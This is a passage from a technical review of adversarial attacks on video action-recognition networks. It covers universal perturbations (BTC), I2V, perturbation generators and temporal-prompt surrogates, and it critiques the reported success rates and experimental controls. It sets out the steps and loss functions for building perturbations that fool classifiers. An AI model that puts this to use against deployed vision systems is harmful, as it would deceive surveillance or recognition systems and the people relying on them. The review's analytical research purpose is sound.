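Consistency-breaking has helped little with a video surrogate in at least one other attack. *From Pretrain to Pain* includes a term that makes the features of neighbouring attacked frames dissimilar, like LCD but with full weight. It attacks networks that find when actions begin and end in long videos, and measures their performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100. The full attack cut the average score from about 50 to 3.3, or to 1.2 with momentum. Without the consistency-breaking term, the scores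 were 4.0 and 1.4. Removing a different term instead, one that contrasts each attacked frame with clean frames, raised the scores to 9.9 and 9.1.

Complete consistency across frames can also weaken an attack. In the white-box comparison by Hwang and colleagues, repeating one pattern in every frame was less effective against all four networks than using a separate pattern for each frame. The comparison did not include a perturbation that changed smoothly over time, which would be closer to what Li and colleagues recommend.

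Li and colleagues compare their attack with that of Wang and colleagues, but the comparison favours their own. Averages calculated from their tables are 66.3% for Li's attack and 51.5% for Wang's on UCF-101, and 75.7% and 68.4% on Kinetics-400. Wang's averages cover four image surrogates, including AlexNet and SqueezeNet, while Li's cover three video networks, all built on 101-layer ResNets. With ResNet-101 alone, Wang's attack reached 68.8% and 79.6%, slightly more than Li's averages. The videos and the combinations of surrogate and target also differ, so neither pair of figures shows which treatment of time is better.

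*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) does not settle the matter either. It includes the background attack among 14 methods that users can run under the same conditions, but it omits the attack by Wang and colleagues and reports no separate success rate for the background attack. A more direct test would be to run Wang and colleagues' method with λ set to −0.01, which would reward similar neighbouring frames instead of penalising them. With the same classifier and videos, any difference from the results at λ = 0.01 would come only from how the attack treats neighbouring frames. Repeating the comparison with a video network as the surrogate would show whether the best sign of λ depends on the kind of network the attacker uses.

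Even if the two signs worked equally well, one kind of perturbation might be easier to detect. *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* suggests checking videos for temporal consistency, because its own perturbations vary from frame to frame. Such a check would find more inconsistency in videos perturbed by LCD or by Kim and colleagues' universal perturbation, which also makes neighbouring frames less alike. It would probably find less with frame mixing, which favours perturbations that agree across the clip.

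## One perturbation for every video

I2V and its extensions compute a new perturbation from scratch for every video, which is probably too slow for a live camera feed. A universal perturbation is a single block of noise that the attacker computes in advance and adds unchanged to any video. The aim is to make the target model misclassify as many videos as possible within the usual budget.

Earlier universal perturbations for video came from attacks on video networks. Pony and colleagues used a colour flicker, and Xie, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, optimised a noise generator to produce theirs. Such perturbations can lose some of their effect when the target's clip starts at an unexpected frame.

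Kim and colleagues make a universal perturbation for videos using only ImageNet images and an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They call the method Breaking Temporal Consistency (BTC).

### Training noise on still pictures

The perturbation consists of *N* noise frames, δ¹ to δᴺ, with *N* = 32 in the main experiments. The training set has ten pictures from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The algorithm runs as follows:

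1. Set every value in all noise frames to 0.01 on the scale of 0 to 255.
2. Take the next picture *x* and the next noise frame δⁿ.
3. Add δⁿ to the picture. Make four more versions by adding the noise frames one and two places before and after δⁿ to the same picture, and another four by adding random noise of up to 16 grey levels.
4. Run all nine versions through the classifier and compute the loss from the activations at the middle layer that I2V uses.
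5. Change δⁿ with one Adam step of about one grey level, and clip it to the budget of 16.
6. Go on to the next noise frame and the next picture. After the last noise frame, return to the first.

The loss has two parts. The adversarial loss compares the attacked picture with the *K* = 4 randomly noisy copies, where ηₖ is the random noise:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\!\big(g_l(x+\eta_k),\; g_l(x+\delta^n)\big).$$

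The temporal similarity loss compares the attacked picture with the same picture under neighbouring noise frames:

$$L_{\text{temp}} = \sum_{j \in J} \cos\!\big(g_l(x+\delta^n),\; g_l(x+\delta^{n+j})\big), \qquad J=\{-2,-1,1,2\}.$$

The attacker minimises the unweighted sum of the two terms, so similarity between frames counts as much as similarity to the original. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, the comparable term, local correlation disturbance, had a weight of only 0.01.

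Kim and colleagues add the random noise to keep the perturbation from fitting the training pictures too closely. The random noise also gets the optimisation started. All noise frames are identical at first, so the temporal loss is at its maximum, where its gradient is zero. The adversarial loss has a nonzero gradient there because the noisy copies already differ from the attacked picture.

In one pass through the 10,000 pictures, each noise frame gets about 312 updates, each on a different picture. This takes 90,000 forward passes, as many as I2V uses on 47 clips, and 10,000 backward passes, as many as I2V uses on five clips. After that, attacking another video only requires adding the perturbation to it. If the video is longer than the perturbation, the attacker repeats the noise frames in order until they cover the video.

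### Two ways to make neighbouring frames differ

Kim and colleagues make a "pseudo video" by adding successive noise frames to copies of one picture. The picture doesn't move, so any difference between frames must come from the noise. In an invented example of what the temporal loss rewards, the clean picture has features (4, 3, 0, 0).

| Noise on two successive frames | Features of the two frames | Cosine with clean features | Cosine between the frames |
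|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern | (4, 3, 5, 0) and (4, 3, 5, 0) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Different patterns | (4, 3, 5, 0) and (4, 3, 0, 5) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Different patterns, twice the effect | (4, 3, 10, 0) and (4, 3, 0, 10) | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The first two rows have the same similarity to the clean picture, but the temporal loss is lower in the second. In the third row, the attacker lowers the temporal loss further by making the noise dominate the picture. Both frames show the same picture, which accounts for most of their similarity. Stronger noise in each frame therefore also lowers the temporal loss, and it would make the perturbation more damaging even to a network that ignores the order of frames.

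Kim and colleagues argue that BTC works because it reverses a regularity of natural video, in which neighbouring frames have similar features. They used an image model to measure the similarity between frames of UCF-101 videos. A universal version of I2V lowered the similarity between all pairs of frames, while BTC lowered it particularly between neighbouring frames. Among universal perturbations without access to the target, BTC also moved the video networks' features furthest from their clean values. Both measurements are consistent with an attack on temporal information, but also with one that simply disrupts each frame more strongly.

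An ablation shows that the temporal loss is a better use of computation than extra noisy copies. Using four noisy copies and the two nearest noise frames worked considerably better than using six noisy copies and no temporal loss, although both take the same number of comparisons. The ablation does not show whether the improvement comes from the contrast between frames or from stronger noise in each frame.

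### Results with image surrogates

Kim and colleagues tested the perturbations on the same six types of video network that Wei and colleagues used. They used five random videos per class from Kinetics-400 and the test set of UCF-101. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, BTC had an average success rate of 79.3% on Kinetics-400 and 52.0% on UCF-101, compared with 65.9% and 30.5% for the universal I2V.

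On Kinetics-400 they also compared BTC with universal versions of four methods for attacking image classifiers: momentum, input diversity, translation invariance and scale invariance. Translation invariance smooths the gradient to approximate attacking shifted copies of the picture, and scale invariance uses scaled copies. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Surrogate | Momentum | Input diversity | Translation | Scale | I2V | BTC |
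|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 79.3 |
| VGG-16 | 49.1 | 51.5 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 52.1 | 73.4 |
| SqueezeNet | 49.6 | 49.7 | 59.9 | 52.4 | 60.0 | 64.8 |

BTC had the highest rate with every surrogate, but its lead over I2V ranged from 5 points with SqueezeNet to 21 with VGG-16. The 13-point lead with ResNet-101 is too large to be sampling error, since a rate of 79% on 2,000 videos has a margin of error of about 2 points. But that margin does not cover differences between training runs. All the videos share one perturbation, and a second one trained with different random noise might do somewhat better or worse on all of them.

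Some of the baseline figures look like copying errors. For ResNet-101 and VGG-16, the published rates for input diversity and translation invariance differ by at most 0.02 points on the SlowFast and TPN networks, although one video out of 2,000 changes a rate by 0.05 points. On the non-local networks, the rates for these two methods differ by 5 to 7 points. The momentum rates on the non-local networks are also identical for VGG-16 and SqueezeNet. These oddities do not affect the comparison between BTC and I2V.

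### Videos the target already got wrong

On average, the six networks correctly classified 71.4% of the clean Kinetics-400 videos and 90.4% of the clean UCF-101 videos. If the success rate includes videos that a network misclassifies even without a perturbation, a perturbation that does nothing would score 28.6% on Kinetics-400 and 9.6% on UCF-101.

Kim and colleagues define the rate as the share of attacked videos that the target misclassifies, and do not mention excluding any. Their weakest attacks on UCF-101 are good evidence that they did not. A perturbation with almost no effect would score close to zero if they had excluded the earlier mistakes, and close to the clean error rate if they had not. The five lowest rates they report are these:

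| Surrogate → target | Reported success, % | Target's clean error, % |
|---|---|---|
| Non-local-101 → TPN-101 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| TPN-101 → TPN-101 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| TPN-101 → SlowFast-101 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| Non-local-101 → TPN-50 | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| SlowFast-101 → TPN-101 | 8.6 | 6.4 |

The rates in the UCF-101 comparison almost certainly count the target's mistakes on clean videos as successes, since none is more than 1.7 points below the target's clean error rate. A rate could fall slightly below the clean error rate if the perturbation corrects a few mistakes, or because the researchers used half of the videos to make perturbations and tested only on the other half.

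Let *r* be the reported rate, *e* the clean error rate, and *c* the share of earlier mistakes that the perturbation happens to correct. The success rate *s* on videos that the network originally classified correctly satisfies

$$r = e(1-c) + (1-e)\,s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{r-e(1-c)}{1-e}.$$

Nobody outside the experiment knows *c*. If it is zero, BTC's rate on Kinetics-400 becomes (79.3 − 28.6)/71.4, or about 71%, and I2V's becomes (65.9 − 28.6)/71.4, or about 52%. Applying the same correction to each network separately gives, in percent:

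| Target, Kinetics-400 | Clean error | I2V, reported | I2V, corrected | BTC, reported | BTC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast-50 | 29.0 | 69.3 | 57 | 83.3 | 76 |
| SlowFast-101 | 30.2 | 64.4 | 49 | 77.6 | 68 |
| TPN-50 | 26.1 | 83.9 | 78 | 93.5 | 91 |
| TPN-101 | 25.0 | 73.6 | 65 | 86.2 | 82 |
| Non-local-50 | 30.5 | 53.3 | 33 | 68.3 | 54 |
| Non-local-101 | 30.5 | 51.0 | 29 | 67.0 | 52 |
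| Average | 28.6 | 65.9 | 52 | 79.3 | 71 |

On UCF-101, the averages fall from 52.0% to 47% for BTC and from 30.5% to 23% for I2V. The correction therefore widens BTC's lead to 19 points on Kinetics-400 and 24 points on UCF-101, where BTC succeeds about twice as often as I2V.

The corrected figures are lower bounds. If the perturbation fixed a tenth of the earlier mistakes on Kinetics-400, BTC's true rate would be 75% instead of 71%. The reported 79.3% would require it to fix about a fifth of them, which seems unlikely for noise designed to destroy information. Results for individual videos would show how many it fixed.

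The correction also changes how BTC compares with attacks tailored to each video. Wei and colleagues reached 75.0% on Kinetics-400 and 62.0% on UCF-101 with ordinary I2V and ResNet-101, counting only videos that all six networks had classified correctly. BTC's single perturbation for all videos reaches a corrected 71% on Kinetics-400, slightly below I2V, whereas the uncorrected 79.3% would, surprisingly, have put it above. On UCF-101 it is clearly weaker, at 47%. The two studies used different samples, so these differences are only approximate, but a modest loss on Kinetics-400 and a larger one on UCF-101 seem plausible.

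### Universal perturbations made on video networks

Kim and colleagues also made universal perturbations on three video networks trained on UCF-101, using BIM and a universal version of Temporal Translation, an attack that optimises over time-shifted copies of a clip. The published averages cover all six targets, including the one that matches the surrogate. On UCF-101, that target is the surrogate itself, so the attack is white-box. On Kinetics-400, the two share an architecture, and the surrogate is probably a copy of the target fine-tuned on UCF-101, which gives the attack nearly as great an advantage.

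Leaving out the matching target gives a fairer picture. All figures are reported success rates in percent, without the correction for clean errors.

| Surrogate and method | UCF-101, six targets | UCF-101, without match | Kinetics-400, six targets | Kinetics-400, without match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast-101, BIM | 34.2 | 21.2 | 61.3 | 53.8 |
| SlowFast-101, Temporal Translation | 44.9 | 34.5 | 70.9 | 65.3 |
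| TPN-101, BIM | 33.1 | 20.9 | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| TPN-101, Temporal Translation | 12.0 | 13.0 | 47.7 | 48.3 |
| Non-local-101, BIM | 32.9 | 19.9 | 55.3 | 50.1 |
| Non-local-101, Temporal Translation | 38.7 | 27.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 |
| ResNet-101, BTC | 52.0 | – | 79.3 | – |

The best of these attacks uses SlowFast-101 and Temporal Translation. On the five targets other than SlowFast-101, BTC averages 55.0% on UCF-101 and 79.6% on Kinetics-400. BTC therefore leads it by about 20 points on UCF-101 and 14 on Kinetics-400, compared with 7 and 8 in the published averages. BIM does much worse. With the non-local surrogate, it reaches 19.9% on UCF-101, and nearly half of that comes from mistakes the targets would have made anyway.

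The baselines may be weak, so these results don't show how well video surrogates work in general. Kim and colleagues adapted Temporal Translation to the universal setting themselves. With TPN-101 as both surrogate and target, the adapted attack fooled the network on only 6.9% of UCF-101 videos. The network's clean error rate is 6.4%, so the attack barely worked even with full access to its target. BIM fooled the same network on 94.5% of videos, which suggests a problem with the adapted method or its settings rather than an unusually robust network.

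The choice of training pictures, on the other hand, hardly mattered for BTC. Training the noise on frames from UCF-101 videos instead of ImageNet pictures gave averages of 51.1% on UCF-101 and 79.2% on Kinetics-400, both slightly lower. The noise evidently does not need to be trained on scenes of people performing the actions.

### Shifting the noise and using fewer frames

Kim and colleagues shifted the BTC noise by one to eight frames relative to UCF-101 clips and found that the success rate hardly changed. This was likely because each noise frame is trained on randomly chosen pictures, so nothing ties the fifth noise frame to the fifth frame of a video. By contrast, Pony and colleagues' universal flicker became less effective when they made it work at any starting position.

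Another test used only 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 noise frames, repeated over the 32-frame clip. Even two frames worked about as well as all 32. With two frames, the noise alternates between two fixed patterns, so an attacker needs about 300,000 numbers instead of 4.8 million.

Two alternating noise patterns are nearly enough for the attack, so its temporal part cannot depend on a long or elaborate sequence. It also does not seem to need contrast between frames two places apart. The training loss penalises similarity at that distance, but frames two places apart carry identical noise when two patterns alternate. The remaining contrast is between adjacent frames, and it would strongly affect a filter that subtracts one frame from the next.

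However, SlowFast's Slow pathway skips frames, so it would receive the same one of the two patterns every time, without even this contrast. If two noise frames worked as well against SlowFast as against the other networks, the damage in the Slow pathway would have to come from the pattern itself.

The missing case is *N* = 1, a single noise frame repeated throughout the clip. It removes all variation in the noise over time but still damages individual frames. If one BTC noise frame did nearly as well as two, the temporal loss would help mainly by producing stronger noise. If attack success dropped sharply, that would strongly support the explanation Kim and colleagues prefer. The test should use several noise frames in turn, since one might be unusually strong, and it should include Something-Something as well as UCF-101.

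### Networks that generate perturbations

A universal perturbation is fast because it ignores the content of the video. A generator can be nearly as fast without giving up that information. It is a network *G* that takes a picture and outputs a perturbation in one forward pass. The attacker trains its weights θ once, against a fixed surrogate. With the same feature loss as in I2V, the training objective would be

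$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{x} \cos\!\big(g_l(x+G_\theta(x)),\; g_l(x)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|G_\theta(x)\|_\infty \leq \epsilon.$$

I2V searches for the best δ for each frame separately, whereas the generator learns a general rule for producing δ from a picture. Once the generator is trained, a 32-frame clip takes 32 forward passes, and the attacker no longer needs the surrogate or any gradients. The perturbation may be somewhat weaker than one optimised for the frame, because the same weights have to work for every picture. If the generator receives random noise instead of a picture, its output can be used as a universal perturbation.

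*GCMA* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to attacks from images to videos. Its Generative Cross-Modal Attack trains perturbation generators on ImageNet and uses them against video networks. According to *ReToMe-VA* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the method uses a random motion module and a temporal consistency loss, computed on intermediate features, to narrow the gap between images and video. Both address a weakness of training on still images, which provide no training signal for how a generator's output should change as a scene moves. If the loss rewards consistency, as its name suggests, GCMA treats neighbouring frames in the opposite way from BTC.

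*A temporal-aware generative network for cross-modal video universal adversarial perturbation generation* (Zhang, Sun and Fang, 2026) combines the two lines of work by using a generative network to produce universal perturbations. The attacker needs the generator only to prepare the perturbation, and can then attack each video by adding it to the video, as with BTC.

Generators can also supply the first step of a query attack. *V-DSA*, the method in *Towards Decision-based Sparse Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023), changes only a small set of pixels and sees only the target's predicted label. A cross-modal generator first processes each frame without queries. The attacker then uses queries to improve the result, grouping pixels across frames by optical flow, an estimate of how each point moves. The generator's output only has to be a useful starting point, so success after the queries does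 not measure how well that output transfers by itself.

Speed matters even more for models that process long videos. In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) name computational constraints among the main obstacles to attacking video-language models, and they too train a generator.

An attack that uses a generative model is still slow if the attacker has to optimise the model's output for every video. Gao and colleagues use Stable Diffusion, a model that creates pictures by removing noise in steps, to alter frames without a fixed limit on the change to each pixel. They adjust the model's internal representation of the video during the last five of 20 steps, with 40 rounds of optimisation in all, and compute the gradients through a video classifier. With a 50-layer network called Slow as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on an average of 54.6% of Kinetics-400 videos. This average excludes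 the surrogate and covers only videos that all the networks classified correctly before the attack, so it needs neither of the adjustments required for BTC's comparisons.

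## Teaching the image surrogate about time

I2V and BTC use the image classifier unchanged. Naseer and colleagues first train a small add-on that lets an image transformer process a whole clip and classify the action, then attack the enlarged model. The add-on produces "temporal prompts", extra input vectors for the transformer, whose own weights stay fixed. Adding the prompts to the image model DINO lowers a TimeSformer's accuracy on attacked Kinetics-400 videos from 51.8% to 35.8%.

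The prompts add action labels and the target's training videos to the attack, as well as motion cues. Naseer and colleagues attribute the gain to the motion cues, but several of their own results suggest that the labels and videos matter more.

### From a clip to an action

The image transformers here split a picture into 196 patches and turn each patch into a vector called a token. They add one more vector, the class token, which collects information from the patches through attention. A final layer, or head, computes the class scores from the class token.

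Naseer and colleagues adapted three kinds of image transformer. The DeiT models were trained on labelled ImageNet pictures and come in three sizes, with 5, 22 and 86 million weights. DINO was trained on ImageNet without labels. CLIP was trained on pictures paired with text, so that a picture's features match those of its description. The largest DeiT, DINO and CLIP have the same architecture and differ only in their training.

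The adapted model processes an eight-frame clip as follows:

1. Cut all eight frames into patches, which gives 1,568 tokens.
2. Pass these through the add-on, a single self-attention block in which tokens from different frames can draw on each other.
3. Average the results within each frame. This leaves eight vectors, one temporal prompt per frame.
4. Pick one frame at random and take its 196 patch tokens.
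5. Put the eight prompts, these patches, the image class token and a new temporal class token into one sequence of 206 tokens, and run it through the frozen image transformer.
6. Average the outputs for the temporal class token and the eight prompts, and compute the action scores from this average with a new head.

The prompts keep the computation small. The number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, so feeding all 1,568 patches into the transformer would take nearly 60 times as many comparisons in every layer as using prompts. With prompts, a clip takes 34 billion operations, compared with 141 billion for running the image transformer on each frame and 196 billion for a TimeSformer.

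Training changes only the self-attention block, the temporal class token and the action head, which together have 7.7 million of the adapted model's 95 million weights. Naseer and colleagues trained for 15 passes over the labelled videos, using 16 A100 graphics processors for Kinetics-400 and two for the smaller datasets. The image class token remains usable because the original weights do not change. After training on Kinetics-400, the largest DeiT still classified 81.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 81.8% before.

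### The combined loss

The attacker uses both outputs of the adapted model. Let *h*(*x*) be the action scores from the temporal output and *v*(*x*) the final value of the image class token. The attack maximises

$$J\big(h(x+\delta),\, y\big) - \cos\big(v(x+\delta),\, v(x)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq 16.$$

The first term is the classification loss for the correct action *y*, and the second is a feature loss like I2V's. Any gradient attack, such as FGSM or PGD, can optimise the sum.

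Every frame affects the loss through its own prompt, and the randomly chosen frame also affects it through its patches. The other frames therefore probably receive much smaller gradients, but the difference in size matters less for attacks such as PGD, which use only the gradient's sign.

Without prompts, the attacker has only the feature loss and applies it to each frame separately. This baseline may be weak because it uses the class token after the last layer. In I2V, middle layers worked better than the deepest ones, though the image classifiers there were convolutional. For CLIP, *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that attacking the features of all layers together worked better than attacking the last layer alone. A better feature loss might narrow the gap between the versions with and without prompts.

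### How much the prompts help

The table shows TimeSformer's accuracy in percent under the strongest attack, PGD with momentum and input diversity, with DINO as the surrogate. Naseer and colleagues trained the prompts separately on each dataset's training videos.

| Dataset | Clean | Without prompts | With prompts | Relative reduction from prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 90.6 | 64.9 | 45.2 | 30% |
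| HMDB-51 | 59.1 | 23.1 | 7.3 | 68% |
| Kinetics-400 | 75.6 | 51.8 | 35.8 | 31% |
| Something-Something v2 | 45.1 | 22.6 | 15.8 | 30% |

The prompts raised the success rate on Kinetics-400 from about 31% to 53%. They also helped weaker attacks on the same dataset, lowering accuracy by a further 7 points with FGSM, 13 with plain PGD and 16 with momentum. The prompts also helped against a 3D ResNet.

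The surrogates differed considerably. These are the results of the strongest attack on Kinetics-400, in percent:

| Surrogate | Weights | Accuracy of the adapted surrogate | TimeSformer, no prompts | TimeSformer, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, tiny | 5 million | 44.6 | 59.2 | 48.1 |
| DeiT, small | 22 million | 53.0 | 57.5 | 42.8 |
| DeiT, base | 86 million | 57.0 | 57.8 | 40.6 |
| DINO | 86 million | 57.4 | 51.8 | 35.8 |
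| CLIP | 86 million | 67.3 | 61.0 | 56.7 |

The size of the DeiT hardly matters without prompts, but with them the small model is 5 points better than the tiny one, and the base model gains another 2 points. On UCF-101 and HMDB-51, however, the small model did slightly better than the base model. The larger DeiTs also recognise actions more accurately, so their classification loss probably gives the attacker a better gradient.

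DINO was already 6 points ahead of the same-sized DeiT before it had any prompts. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) found a similar advantage between image models, so DINO's advantage as a surrogate does not depend on video. They attacked a ResNet-50 using PGD with a budget of about 8 grey levels. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.7% to 59.7% with perturbations made on a transformer trained with labels, and to 48.5% with those made on a DINO transformer of the same size.

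### More frames, more prompts

Each frame has its own prompt, so Naseer and colleagues could raise the number of prompts only by using longer clips. TimeSformer's accuracy under the strongest attack fell as follows, in percent:

| Prompts | DINO, Kinetics-400 | DINO, Something-Something v2 | DeiT base, Kinetics-400 | DeiT base, Something-Something v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35.8 | 15.8 | 40.6 | 16.8 |
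| 16 | 35.3 | 14.5 | 38.7 | 15.3 |
| 32 | 22.6 | 8.3 | 23.1 | 10.4 |

The researchers conclude that more temporal information makes the attack transfer better. But on Kinetics-400, increasing the number of prompts from 8 to 16 barely helped, while increasing it to 32 lowered the target models' accuracy by 13 to 16 points. Motion doesn't obviously explain this sudden improvement in the attack.

Part of the drop may also come from the longer clips rather than the prompts. TimeSformer may be less accurate on 32-frame clips to begin with, or any attack may work better on them. Naseer and colleagues do not report TimeSformer's accuracy on clean 32-frame clips, or how well the attack without prompts works on them. The adapted surrogate may also recognise actions better with 32 frames simply because it has more pictures to work from.

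### Why CLIP transfers poorly

CLIP adapted to video better than any other surrogate, yet its perturbations transferred worst. Naseer and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards text. Perturbations made on the original CLIP contain visible traces of lettering, which fool CLIP but have little effect on networks trained without text. The researchers also used 1,000 ImageNet pictures to compare the models' image features with CLIP's text features for descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". The average cosine similarity was 0.31 for CLIP, 0.005 for DeiT and 0.002 for DINO.

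The lettering fits this explanation, but the similarities add little support for it. CLIP's training makes its image features resemble its text features. DeiT and DINO had no such training, so their similarity to CLIP's text features would be near zero whatever their own features represent. A more useful test would be to suppress the lettering during the attack and see whether transfer improves.

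Shared training data may matter too. Bertasius and colleagues initialize TimeSformer's spatial and temporal attention layers with the weights of an image transformer, and *VidConv* lists TimeSformer as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. DeiT and DINO also learned from ImageNet, whereas CLIP did not. *As Firm As Their Foundations* reports the opposite ranking for targets built on CLIP, with perturbations from an encoder trained on images and text transferring much better than those from encoders of the same design trained for classification. Perhaps CLIP would be the best surrogate for a video network initialized with CLIP's weights.

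An attack can also transfer poorly because its loss doesn't suit the surrogate. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tried to make ImageNet classifiers label pictures "hen". Three existing attacks succeeded on 41%, 65% and 67% of pictures on average when the surrogate was an ImageNet ResNet-50, but on only 9%, 11% and 28% when it was CLIP. An attack that Xu and colleagues designed for CLIP reached 70%. It aligns the shift that the perturbation causes in a picture's features with the difference between two text descriptions. These were targeted attacks on still pictures with a perturbation budget of 32, so the rates don't carry over to video, but they show that CLIP can be a good surrogate for networks trained without text if the loss suits it.

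### Do the prompts capture motion?

Naseer and colleagues offer two visual signs that their models use motion, but neither is specific to motion. The first is that attention maps show the temporal class token focusing on the action more than the image class token does. A network trained to recognise actions in single photographs would also learn to focus on the performer. The second is that the perturbation changes from frame to frame, but I2V's perturbations do too, even though I2V processes each frame separately.

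They also shuffled the frames and measured how well the adapted models still recognised the action. *VidConv* contains the same test for full video networks, including TimeSformer and Swin-B, another video transformer. Accuracy in percent:

| Model | Kinetics-400, normal | Kinetics-400, shuffled | Something-Something v2, normal | Something-Something v2, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT base with prompts | 57.0 | 57.1 | 17.5 | 16.9 |
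| DINO with prompts | 57.4 | 55.7 | 17.4 | 17.1 |
| CLIP with prompts | 67.3 | 66.2 | 19.9 | 19.1 |
| TimeSformer | 78 | 78 | 59.5 | 46.0 |
| Swin-B | 80.6 | 77.6 | 69.6 | 25.0 |

Naseer and colleagues describe the small losses as robustness to temporal variation, but they are also evidence that the adapted models make little use of frame order. The Kinetics-400 results reveal little about the prompts, since TimeSformer does not lose accuracy there either. The Something-Something results are more informative, because shuffling lowers TimeSformer's accuracy by about 13 points and the adapted DINO's by only 0.3. *Time Is MattEr* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also measured the TimeSformer drop.

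The design of the adapted model may even rule out any use of order. Self-attention treats its inputs as an unordered set unless each token carries a marker of its position, and Naseer and colleagues describe no marker for a frame's place in time. Without one, shuffling the frames only shuffles the eight prompts and their outputs *u*₁ to *u*₈. The model then averages these with the output *u*₀ of the temporal class token,

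$$\frac{1}{9}\Big(u_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{8} u_k\Big),$$

and the average is the same in any order. The small differences in the table would then come from the random choice of frames. On HMDB-51, the adapted DINO was in fact one point more accurate on shuffled clips.

Even so, an unordered set of frames contains some information about movement. If a cup is on the left in some frames and on the right in others, a model can tell that it moved, though not in which direction. But the adapted models recognised only 11 to 20% of the actions in Something-Something, which suggests that they learned little about movement. In *AIM* (2023), a frozen image model that processes frames separately, with only its head trained, reached 15.1%, compared with 59.5% for a fully trained video model.

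The results on the target model, TimeSformer, are another reason for doubt. Shuffling the frames of Kinetics-400 videos doesn't reduce its accuracy, so an attack can hardly gain 16 points there by disrupting how it uses frame order. If the prompts mainly disrupted motion, they should help most on Something-Something, where TimeSformer depends more on motion. But the relative reduction in accuracy was about 30% there, the same as on UCF-101 and Kinetics-400. Weak prompts could also explain this, because an adapted model that recognises only 17% of the actions provides a poor gradient for the attack.

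### Labels make most of the difference

Unlike the version without prompts, the version with prompts uses the label of each attacked video, has trained on labelled videos from the target's dataset, and processes the frames together. Naseer and colleagues ran two further experiments that separate the effects of some of these differences. In the first, they trained the prompts on one dataset and attacked videos from another, using only the feature loss. In the second, they trained all the weights of the image model on video along with the prompts. The table shows TimeSformer's accuracy under attack, in percent, with DINO as the surrogate.

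| Version of the attack | Uses labels of attacked videos | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | no | 64.9 | 23.1 |
| Prompts trained on Kinetics-400 | no | 63.2 | 22.9 |
| Prompts trained on Something-Something v2 | no | 62.9 | 21.6 |
| Prompts trained on the target's dataset | yes | 45.2 | 7.3 |
| Same, with all weights trained | yes | 56.3 | 13.6 |

Without labels and the target's training videos, the prompts lower accuracy by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error for 1,500 videos. The full attack lowers it by 16 to 20 points. Prompts trained on Something-Something should have had the best chance of learning about motion in general, but they hardly did better than those trained on Kinetics-400.

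The last row supports the same conclusion. Naseer and colleagues write that training all the weights makes the surrogate more accurate on video, but it makes DINO a worse surrogate by 11 points on UCF-101. They argue that the training erases the original image features, on which the feature loss depends. This explanation seems plausible. The same change made the base DeiT worse by 4 points on UCF-101 and made almost no difference on HMDB-51.

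One result supports Naseer and colleagues. They used the same method on rendered views of 3D objects, with one prompt per view, against a network that combines several views. They again trained with labels, but nothing moves in these pictures. On shaded renderings, the prompts lowered the target's accuracy only from 80.2% to 78.6% with DINO, and raised it from 85.1% to 86.3% with the base DeiT. Training with labels therefore does not always produce a large gain. But recognising objects from renderings is a very different task, and ImageNet models may already have most of the features it needs.

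### A control without motion

Testing a surrogate that processes each frame separately but is otherwise the same would settle the matter. It would have the same frozen DINO, labelled videos, number of trainable weights and both losses. The add-on would produce a prompt from one frame, the transformer would process that prompt with the patches of the same frame, and the model would then average the action scores over the clip.

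If this surrogate also brought TimeSformer down to about 36% on Kinetics-400, labels and training on the right actions would explain the gain. If accuracy stayed near 52%, the gain would have to come from the interaction between frames. A result in between would show how much each contributes. The same comparison on Something-Something should include Swin-B as a target, because Swin-B depends on frame order much more than TimeSformer does.

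A second control would keep the original add-on but train it on motionless clips, each made by repeating one frame eight times. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) feeds a TimeSformer both shuffled clips and clips of one repeated frame for a different purpose, to isolate what a video network can learn from appearance alone. It also runs an image transformer on each frame and averages the results. Repeating one frame removes variety as well as motion, so a weaker attack after this training would be harder to interpret than the result of the first control.

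### What this attacker needs

An attacker using I2V needs only an ImageNet classifier, but one using temporal prompts needs the target's training data, the correct action label for every video under attack, and enough hardware to train the add-on.

These requirements are easy to meet when the target was trained on a public dataset. A network that a security company trained on its own footage, with a private list of actions, would be harder to attack because the attacker would have to guess the list and collect videos of those actions. The experiment with prompts from other datasets suggests that an attacker who cannot do this gains almost nothing over using the plain image model. The attack in *From Pretrain to Pain* needs neither labels nor such videos, because its surrogate is the video model from which the target was built.

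## Which video networks resist: 3D convolutions, transformers and defended models

The same perturbations can fool one video network much more often than another. Perturbations that Wei and colleagues made frame by frame on an image ResNet-101 fooled a 50-layer TPN on 90% of Kinetics-400 videos but a 101-layer non-local network on only 56%. On UCF-101, however, the non-local networks were among the easiest to fool. Whether 3D convolutional networks or transformers resist better also depends on the dataset, and sometimes on the attack. Several defences reduce the damage from perturbations made on video networks, but the studies discussed here did not test them against perturbations made on image models.

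### Six networks with 3D convolution

These are the success rates of I2V with ResNet-101 as the surrogate, next to each target's accuracy on clean videos, all in percent:

| Target | UCF-101, clean accuracy | UCF-101, attack success | Kinetics-400, clean accuracy | Kinetics-400, attack success |
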